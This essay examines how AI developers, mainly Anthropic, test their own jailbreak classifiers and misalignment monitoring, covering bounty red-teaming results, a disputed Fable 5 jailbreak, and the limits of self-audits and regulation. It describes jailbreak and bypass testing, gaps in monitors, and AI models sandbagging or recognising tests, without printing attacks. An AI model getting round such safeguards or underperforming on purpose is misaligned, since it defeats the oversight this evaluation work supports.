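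## Do AI developers' tests of their own safeguards have the same limits?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also attack their own defences and publish some of the results. Their most capable models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so the companies add safeguards against such misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place "and how they test them".

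Most of the limits of security vendors' self-tests also apply to AI developers' tests of their own safeguards. But Anthropic's best-documented test was more demanding in several ways than most of the vendors' tests, and AI developers also face some problems that antivirus companies don't.

### A filter for text

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get around this training with inputs called jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second safeguard, which Anthropic built to catch jailbreaks. It consists of two other language models trained as classifiers. One scores what the user sends. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If that score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

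Anthropic's classifier closely resembles a malware detector, except that it reads text instead of files. Anthropic used a language model to generate much of the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. It then created more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreaks to them, much as CrowdStrike alters malware samples to train its detectors.

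Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as before. An early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version, with recalibrated thresholds and other improvements, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Suppose ten conversations in every million are real attempts to get help with a chemical weapon, and the later version stops 95% of them. It would add about 3,800 refusals per million conversations, and only about one in 400 would be justified.

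Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the figure is based on about 19 extra refusals. They found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, which affects people who study or work with chemicals more.

### The system people attacked and the system Anthropic could use

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, to pay outsiders to attack the strict early version. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions their jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part.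 It estimates that they spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the participants' 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports included answers with that much detail to more than six questions. When Anthropic required the same detail as from a model without safeguards, no report included answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

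The attackers in this test were adaptive, because Anthropic explained the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed before letting them try once more. They also attacked a working chatbot rather than a model on its own. But no company could sell a chatbot that refuses 44% of what people send it, just as no vendor could sell the contest-winning malware detector that flagged most clean files.

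The version that Anthropic could actually use got a different test:

| | Bounty programme | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Attacker | About 183 people | 5,681 prepared jailbreak attempts |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attempts blocked, compared with 14% without the classifiers |

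The prepared attempts used kinds of jailbreak and rewriting that Anthropic had left out of the training data. The 95% therefore measures more than how well the classifiers learned their training examples. Some of the attempts were designed to get past classifiers. But the list of attempts was fixed, so the test did not cover the way people can adapt their attempts to the defence they face.

The paper's summary gives the 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38 points within a few sentences of each other. It distinguishes an "early" system from "enhanced" classifiers, but a hurried reader could still conclude that people had spent 3,000 hours failing to break the usable, enhanced version. The stand-in problem applies here too, because those people attacked the early system. Sharma and colleagues say the results for a similar improved version may not be fully representative, because the participants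 hadn't targeted it.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and let anyone attack it. Of the 339 people who took part, four got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One in 339 is about 0.3%, which is compatible with the bounty programme's result, because by the rule of three, zero successes among 183 people could still mean that up to 1.6% of such people can find a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because neither group was a random sample and the two systems differed. The bounty result sounds much more reassuring when described as "nobody found one in thousands of hours" than as "perhaps one person in a hundred could", and a popular chatbot has far more than 339 users.

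The bounty programme's payments may also have limited what it found. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants were paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model, so they might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

### When the filter works and the system fails

One report to the bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but that a mistake elsewhere in the system had let a little more text through after each flag. Anthropic therefore didn't count the report as a failure of the classifier.

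Cylance had argued that an attack on one component didn't defeat its whole product. Here the classifier worked, but the system around it failed. The distinction matters to an engineer fixing the mistake, but much less to a user who wanted the forbidden text. Testing the classifier alone could not have found the problem.

Anthropic also measured what each layer contributed, whereas Kaspersky only listed its layers. On a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme, a model with refusal training alone gave a harmful answer 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that the input classifier let through, which suggests that the two don't miss all the same things.

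The 14% is less alarming than it looks, because even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues think participants changed the questions so much to get past the filters that most no longer asked for anything dangerous. Trend Micro had the same problem with altered malware that no longer worked.

Someone must also decide whether an answer that gets through is harmful. Anthropic used a language model to compare each answer with a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, partly because long answers earned credit simply for their length. This is plausible, and would mean the safeguards worked better than the scores suggest. But they also acknowledge that the grading could err in either direction, and Anthropic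 was judging whether attacks on its own system had succeeded.

### An outside finding that shut a model down

Outsiders have also tested the successor to these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system. Outsiders carried out these attacks but the developer wrote the paper, so the testing is not fully independent unless the outsiders also publish.

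A much less cooperative test came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose abilities it described as similar to those of an earlier model that it had considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It kept a version without the strict safeguards, Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted organisations. The safety of the public release therefore depended largely on the safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak that made Fable give hacking help it wasn't supposed to give.

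On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic disputed the scope of the finding. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amodei told officials Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. Anthropic also maintained that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

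Both sides could be right. Anthropic's claim was comparative, like a vendor's claim that its detector has become harder to fool. A safeguard can be the best yet and still not be good enough for a particular model. The word "narrow" may also be less reassuring for hacking than for weapons. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. But a single answer that identifies a usable software flaw could do harm by itself.

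The public can't settle the argument, because neither side published the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share the details of such discussions. The public doesn't know how often the bypass worked, how many attempts it took or what it produced. Amazon also has a stake in the matter because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, although it is hard to see what it stood to gain from the shutdown.

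The dispute lasted 18 days. Tom's Hardware reports that the fix was a single filter tuned to block the technique Amazon had flagged, and that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its controls. Anthropic also says it addressed the directive with new safeguards. CERT/CC's doubt about the Cylance patch applies here too, because blocking one technique doesn't show that the filter would block similar ones. CAISI may have checked whether it would. But administration officials had reportedly told CAISI shortly before Fable's release to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, so outsiders can't see the test behind the government's decision.

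### Evidence that outsiders don't see

The clearest example of withheld evidence concerns a different safeguard, the monitoring Anthropic uses to catch its own models misbehaving. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is low. The public version omits some material, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version.

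In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

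As in the earlier calculation about unpublished tests, a reader who sees only the favourable evidence will be too confident. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public version still made the monitoring look better than the full version did.

METR's review was also limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, evidence that the company had already selected and written up. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither, and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

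METR had much greater access for a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about safeguards, but it shows that an evaluator with more access may not be able to publish what it sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers of a vendor's blog post usually don't know that anything is missing.

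Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

Cotra's more basic complaint, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about loss of control over AI systems, but the figures for misuse safeguards have a similar weakness. Anthropic measured its 95% on its own collection of attempts and questions, using its own definition of success, so a rival that reported 97% on a different collection might have the weaker filter.

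### Which version did the testers use?

Antivirus vendors often object that outsiders tested the wrong version of a product or switched off part of it. An AI developer could make the same objection, because a model can have different protections depending on how customers access it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differed mainly in their safeguards, so a jailbreak test of one would be weak evidence about the other.

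Suppose outsiders test a chatbot through its API, and the company replies that some of its safeguards are active only on the website. The testers could then repeat the test on the website. If the results were similar, the missing safeguards couldn't explain much of the failure rate. For Cylance's critics, the equivalent test would have been to run every altered file against the complete product.

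Anyone testing a safeguard therefore has to specify how they access the model. Other companies build products on the developer interface, and a criminal can open an account there too, so it isn't an artificial setting like a command-line scanner on VirusTotal.

### What the misusers do

Developers' published reports on the misuse they detect offer some evidence about real attackers. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons, and he refers to the company's threat report. Some of these may not have been real attempts, since a developer often can't tell a would-be attacker from a curious student.

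OpenAI's reports also cover more ordinary misuse of its chatbot, ChatGPT, such as influence campaigns whose operators used it to write articles and social media posts until the company banned their accounts.

Someone running such a campaign may not need a jailbreak, because a request for a news article looks much the same whoever plans to publish it. A filter could stop every jailbreak in a developer's collection and still let that request through. Packing played a similar role for malware.

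Misuse reports are also limited to the misuse that a developer notices, much as the phishing study was limited to pages that had left a detector unsure. If someone used a subtle jailbreak and the filter scored the conversation as harmless, the report would probably omit the case. The reports therefore show that simple misuse happens, but are poor evidence that sophisticated misuse is absent.

### Bad news that Anthropic published

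Developers sometimes publish evidence against their own safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

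A company loses sales by holding back a product, so the delay is stronger evidence than a statement of concern. None of the security vendors' publications describes delaying a release because a detector failed the vendor's own test. But the announcement gives no error rate and doesn't define the standard, so outsiders can't tell from it how weak the classifiers were or how much they will have to improve.

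The pause may also have hurt Anthropic's business less than it seems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. They may have risen for other reasons, but the pause didn't frighten investors. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. After the Fable order, Anthropic also had reason to fear that releasing another model with a weak filter would lead to another shutdown, which would be worse for business than a delay.

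The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic admitted in the report to an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and that it raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists another of the report's admissions, a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

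These admissions are credible for the same reason as Kaspersky's account of its failed spam defence. They also show that good results on a collection of jailbreaks don't protect anyone if the classifier isn't working properly where the attack takes place. Anthropic's other checks didn't reveal the gap for eleven months.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

When an antivirus product misses a new piece of malware, some customers are harmed, but the vendor can usually get a sample and update the product. The first successful misuse of an AI model might contribute to an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, so a low average failure rate is less reassuring for AI safeguards.

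The earlier break-even rule shows how much this changes the trade-off. Suppose one conversation in a million is an attack, and a successful attack does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. If a filter is 95% accurate, it would then be worth giving up as much as 47.5 percentage points of accuracy to stop the attacks, which would justify even the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. If a successful attack does only a thousand times as much harm, the acceptable loss falls to about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knows the attack rate or the relative harm well, so a developer can defend almost any threshold.

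An attacker needs more than one harmful answer to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process as a series of steps and assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent and the attacker needs detailed answers to all of them, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They describe their model as illustrative, and this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An attacker who can find the blocked steps in a textbook, or get them from a different model, has a much better chance.

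AI developers also lack the antivirus industry's supply of labelled attacks. Antivirus companies eventually recognise many of the files they miss, as the hard files in *EMBER2024* show, but a developer whose model helps someone plan an attack may never find out. Checking random conversations doesn't help much when attacks are rare. If ten conversations in a million are real attempts, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it. The shortage of real examples is one reason to train a filter on synthetic ones, but it also makes it hard to check how closely the synthetic examples resemble what attackers write.

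AI developers have one advantage over antivirus vendors when a model runs on the developer's own servers. They can count blocked requests, look for patterns across conversations and ban the account, which an antivirus vendor can't do with a private copy of its product. In the bounty programme, Anthropic counted participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. On the ordinary service, a record like that could attract attention, so the programme may have given attackers more freedom than usual. Developers lose much of this advantage if banned users can easily open new accounts, and all of it if they release the model for people to run on their own computers.

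The last difference is that the tester may be an AI. In 2025, Anthropic used language models to write attacks for training its classifiers and to grade the answers that got through. By August 2026, its risk report included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment of Claude. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Malware vendors' attack programs can be weak, but they don't deliberately underperform. A language model used to search for jailbreaks might, and if it found none, the result alone wouldn't show whether the filter was strong or the search was weak. Language models can underperform on chosen tasks when prompted to, and Anthropic lists such underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the ways a misaligned model could do harm.

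## What would make a developer's own test count as strong evidence?

Readers can judge a developer's test only if the developer explains how it ran the test, and they have more reason to believe the explanation if somebody else controlled part of the work.

### What a report should disclose

Each item below guards against a mistake that readers could make, or have made, about a real test.

| What to disclose | Error it prevents | Example |
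|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Taking a result for a stand-in as a result for the product | Databases list Kaspersky's product model as the target of an attack on a similar one |
| Active layers and settings | Reading a test of one component as a test of the whole product | Skylight's "universal" bypass of Cylance |
| What the attackers knew | Mistaking an uninformed attacker's failure for strength | An Android defence missed 3% of malware in one test and 95% in another |
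| Hours, money and queries spent | Treating a short or unskilled search as a thorough one | CUJO AI needed about 5,000 queries where contest winners needed 320 |
| Kinds of attack kept out of training | Assuming that a system resists attacks in general when it only recognises its training examples | CrowdStrike's rise from 80% to 90% |
| All attempts, including failures | Taking the best result for a typical one | The single PDF that Google's researchers got through Gmail |
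| False positive rate | Mistaking strictness for accuracy | Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of traffic |
| Margin of error | Ranking systems by differences that chance could explain | Products that stop 197 and 200 of 200 threats |
| Who decided on publication, and when | Assuming that the published evidence is all there is | The examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report |

The developer also has to define a successful attack in the report. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should describe the attacker's goal in relation to the whole system, because real attackers want more than to evade a model. An attack can change the detector's verdict without putting working malware on a victim's computer, so a developer who counts only changed verdicts should disclose that.

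A list like this does little if developers don't fill it in. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding a security section to model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training, uses and limits. But she cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Developers completed the sections on training and citations most often. They seem to skip the parts that take the most work or could embarrass them, so somebody outside the company probably has to check for blank sections.

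### A model disclosure

Here is what a short disclosure might look like for an invented malware detector called Marlin. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

> The company tested Marlin 4.2, the static model that customers now use, at its default threshold, where it detects 92% of new malware (18,400 of 20,000 files) and wrongly flags 12 of 1,000,000 benign files (6 to 21). Two employees and two outside contractors spent 600 hours attacking the model and made 41,000 scans. They knew which features it uses and saw its verdicts but not its scores. The company paid the contractors $60,000. The team started from 500 malicious files, drawn at random from those that Marlin had detected, and counted an altered file as an escape only if it still did harm when run. Using kinds of alteration that had appeared in training, the team got 40 files past the model, or 8% (6% to 11%). Using kinds kept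 out of training, it got 155 past, or 31% (27% to 35%). The team then ran those 155 files on computers with the complete product, including cloud checks and behaviour monitoring but no human analysts. Nine did harm, or 1.8% of the original 500 (1% to 3%), though nobody had adapted the files to the complete product. This was the third round of testing this year. In the first two, on earlier versions, 52% and 44% of files escaped with alterations kept out of training. The company registered its plan before testing and promised to publish any result. It is withholding the altered files and the method, which an outside auditor has examined.

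From these figures, the company could accurately advertise that its product stopped 98% of attacks or that its model stopped 92%, while a competitor could accurately say that 31% got past the model. Readers need the whole disclosure to see that the 98% is for files designed to beat one layer, and that an attacker who also studied the other layers might do much better.

Marlin detects 92% of new malware and still detects 69% of that after the less familiar alterations. The company didn't combine these disclosed figures, but together they imply that the model would catch about 63 of every 100 new malware files altered in those ways. The intervals account for chance in which files the team drew, but not for the team's skill, and a better team might have got 400 of the 500 past the model.

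### Ways to add independence

Everything in Marlin's disclosure could be false or selective. Outsiders can reduce that risk by taking over some of the developer's control of the test. There are six ways to do this, with different drawbacks.

| Measure | What the developer gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | Freedom to hide a bad result | Possible embarrassment |
| Bounty | Choice of attackers | Prizes, and staff to check the reports |
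| Legal protection for good-faith researchers | Power to sue or ban testers | Harder to act against misusers who pose as researchers |
| Confidential access for auditors | Sole access to the evidence | Fees, staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Government testing | Choice of tester, and perhaps of release date | Public money and delay |
| Neutral body that publishes both sides' figures | The last word on the result | A small permanent staff |

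A developer can register a test in advance by filing its plan with an outside body. This costs almost nothing and keeps the developer from running several tests in secret and publishing only the best result. But a developer can still rehearse in private and register only once it expects to pass. The developer also can't list an adaptive attacker's tactics in advance, because they depend on what the attacker discovers. The plan can still set the target, the attackers' budget, the definition of success and the publication date.

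Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bounties, along with closer cooperation between companies and academics. A bounty brings in people the developer wouldn't have thought to hire, but the size of the prize limits who takes part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report in its bounty programme. A researcher who expected to spend 100 hours for a 10% chance at the full amount would earn about $15 an hour on average, far less than a skilled security consultant can earn. If nobody claims a prize, the safeguard may be strong or the prize may be too small. The developer also sets the rules for which attacks win.

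Legal protection would help researchers like Fleshman and colleagues, whose licences stopped them from naming the antivirus products they tested. It costs little, but it doesn't give anyone access to a system. It also creates a problem for AI developers that antivirus vendors mostly avoid, because a researcher testing a chatbot for jailbreaks sends the same messages as someone who wants the forbidden answers. Someone caught misusing the chatbot could therefore claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register first would reduce that risk, but whoever runs the register could turn away critics.

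A neutral body can be useful without running any tests. When CERT/CC published Skylight's and Cylance's figures side by side, customers could see that even Cylance's own figure was bad, but not why the two differed. A body with slightly more power could require both sides to state their sample sizes and definitions, then have each side test the other's files. That would cost much less than a full independent test and might have settled the Cylance dispute in days. But this works only when an outsider has a result to compare with the developer's, and most safeguards have no outside result.

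### Auditors that the company chooses and pays

An auditor with confidential access can see attacks, logs and failures that would be dangerous to publish. The auditor's independence depends partly on who hires it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results".

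That condition prevents a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but the prospect of future work can still influence the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the auditor $600,000 in expected fees for the next year alone.

As with secret tests, a developer can also improve its odds by sounding out several auditors and choosing one that would pass its safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is weak, and each of five auditors would independently have a 30% chance of passing it. A developer that can sound out all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass. The public sees one favourable audit whether the developer approached one auditor or five.

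A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on the industry, and making developers publicly explain why they dismissed an auditor. However, assigned auditors may know less about the system, and a levy needs a law. Licensing auditors is a weaker remedy because a regulator could withdraw a licence from an auditor that kept passing bad safeguards only after some of those safeguards had failed.

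An auditor also needs evidence the developer didn't create for the audit. In the opinion article *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without "contemporaneous records", or records made as events happen. For a safeguard test, this could mean automatically recording every attack in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. An auditor could then compare the number of attempts in the log with the number reported. METR couldn't make this check when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because it worked from a document the company had already written.

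Embedded evaluators would go further. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. They could watch a test as it happens and ask about tests that nobody wrote up. However, evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and they still need the company's permission to stay unless a law gives them that right.

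Government testers don't depend on the developer for business. But they may keep their evidence secret, as the US government did in the Fable 5 dispute, and then their involvement adds authority but the public learns little from it. Governments also need people who understand the systems. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, stressed the importance of "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies" in an interview for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

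### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no federal law requiring such audits, only promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should assess the same thing, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

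The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new ones:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
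| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Since the standards are internal, a company could choose both the auditor and the test, although the six have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards. The five commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

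Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". Judged by the disclosure list, the accord is an improvement over a company reporting only to itself, but readers outside the company may see no more evidence than before.

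Congress has considered stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports, model cards and continuing risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties would vary with the developer's size. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11, including one that would require outside audits, had reached a full House vote.

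Anthropic's leaked draft would have set a high bar for government action. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test a developer's models periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A safeguard test rarely produces evidence of such a risk, because it can show that people got past a filter in 20 hours but not that somebody is about to use the answers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its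 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar complaints from safety advocates.

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November is stricter. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government could block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined procedure so that they aren't arbitrary or secret, which seems to be a lesson from the Fable order. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier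 Essay*). If passing an audit did give that protection, companies would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis, because a $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this by varying duties with size. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own releases, which would be an unusual request from a company that expected to control the regulator. The charge is a good reason to look closely at who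 licenses and picks the testers, but it doesn't show that developers can test themselves adequately.

Any US law may have to wait. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that Senate Democrats plan to make AI a priority, but Cohen expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had binding power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models. A developer can't avoid such a test by declining to take part or by hiring a friendlier tester. But this power doesn't by itself ensure that the Commission will test models on a set schedule or that the public will see the results.

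### Lessons from antivirus testing

Vendors were free to leave MITRE's evaluations, and many did. Members of the accord can also leave, and there are only six to begin with. A company that withdrew would attract attention, but it could cite other priorities, as some of the security vendors did. Voluntary schemes may be most vulnerable when they become demanding, because a company that expects a bad audit gains the most by leaving.

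Antivirus testing also shows that companies tune their products to public tests. AI testers could measure this effect directly. Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 jailbreaks, publishes a random 500 and keeps the rest secret. If a safeguard later stops 99% of the published half and 80% of the secret half, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably trained on the published ones. The 80% is the better estimate of how the safeguard would handle other jailbreaks collected the same way.

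Keeping the second half secret is harder for AI than for malware. A laboratory can scan files on an offline computer, so the vendor needn't see them. But when it tests a model that runs on the developer's servers, it sends the developer every question. After one round, the secret jailbreaks are in the developer's logs, and its engineers could add them to the training data without anyone outside knowing. A laboratory would have to write new jailbreaks each time, get the developer to promise not to look, or run the model on computers the developer doesn't control. The last option protects the test best, but it would also worry a company that fears theft of its model the most.

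Antivirus laboratories repeat their tests every few months, a practice worth copying. A safeguard can change with any update to the model, the filters or the settings, and Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its own classifiers for eleven months. An annual audit could easily miss a gap that opened soon after it ended. Short automated checks of the live service, run by an outsider at unannounced times, would be better at finding such gaps, though worse at finding new attacks.

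The laboratories prefer to give every product the same threats, which makes scores comparable. This works less well for safeguards, because the most informative attacks on a safeguard are the ones designed for it. A test programme probably needs both a common set of attacks for comparison and custom attacks, which should be reported separately with the hours they took.

### How much should stay secret?

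Full disclosure can help attackers even when it doesn't include a working jailbreak. A criminal can learn from Marlin's disclosure that unfamiliar alterations work about four times as often as familiar ones. If Marlin had broken the 31% down by kind of alteration, the criminal would also know which kinds to try first. An attacker with a list of active layers knows what to prepare for, while Facebook's spam defence benefits from leaving spammers unsure which layer blocked them.

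A criminal probably couldn't use most of the items on the disclosure list, such as the false positive rate, the margin of error, the number of earlier test rounds or the name of the person who approved publication. A developer that cites security as its reason for leaving those out should have to explain how a criminal could use them.

Confidential review can cover much of the rest. The developer publishes the figures and gives the attacks to an auditor, who states whether the withheld material supports the published conclusion. Amodei proposes something similar for serious incidents, where independent evaluators or regulators would receive key sensitive details. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that such a statement can be informative, but readers had to trust METR's judgment.

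A less obvious drawback of confidential review is that few people take part. Tramèr and colleagues could break thirteen published defences because they could study them in detail, and none of the developers had asked them to try. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw. Three auditors would find it 27% of the time, while 50 outside researchers would find it more than 99% of the time. Real reviewers tend to try some of the same things, so the true gap is probably smaller, but an auditor's approval of a secret safeguard still can't replace years of attacks by outside researchers.

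A time limit on secrecy may be the best compromise for weaknesses that a developer can fix. The developer reports the flaw to an auditor at once, repairs it, and publishes the details after an agreed period. A weakness with no known fix is harder to handle, because the period might never end. The public could at least learn that the weakness exists, how the auditor rates it and what the developer has restricted in the meantime, even if the attack stays secret.
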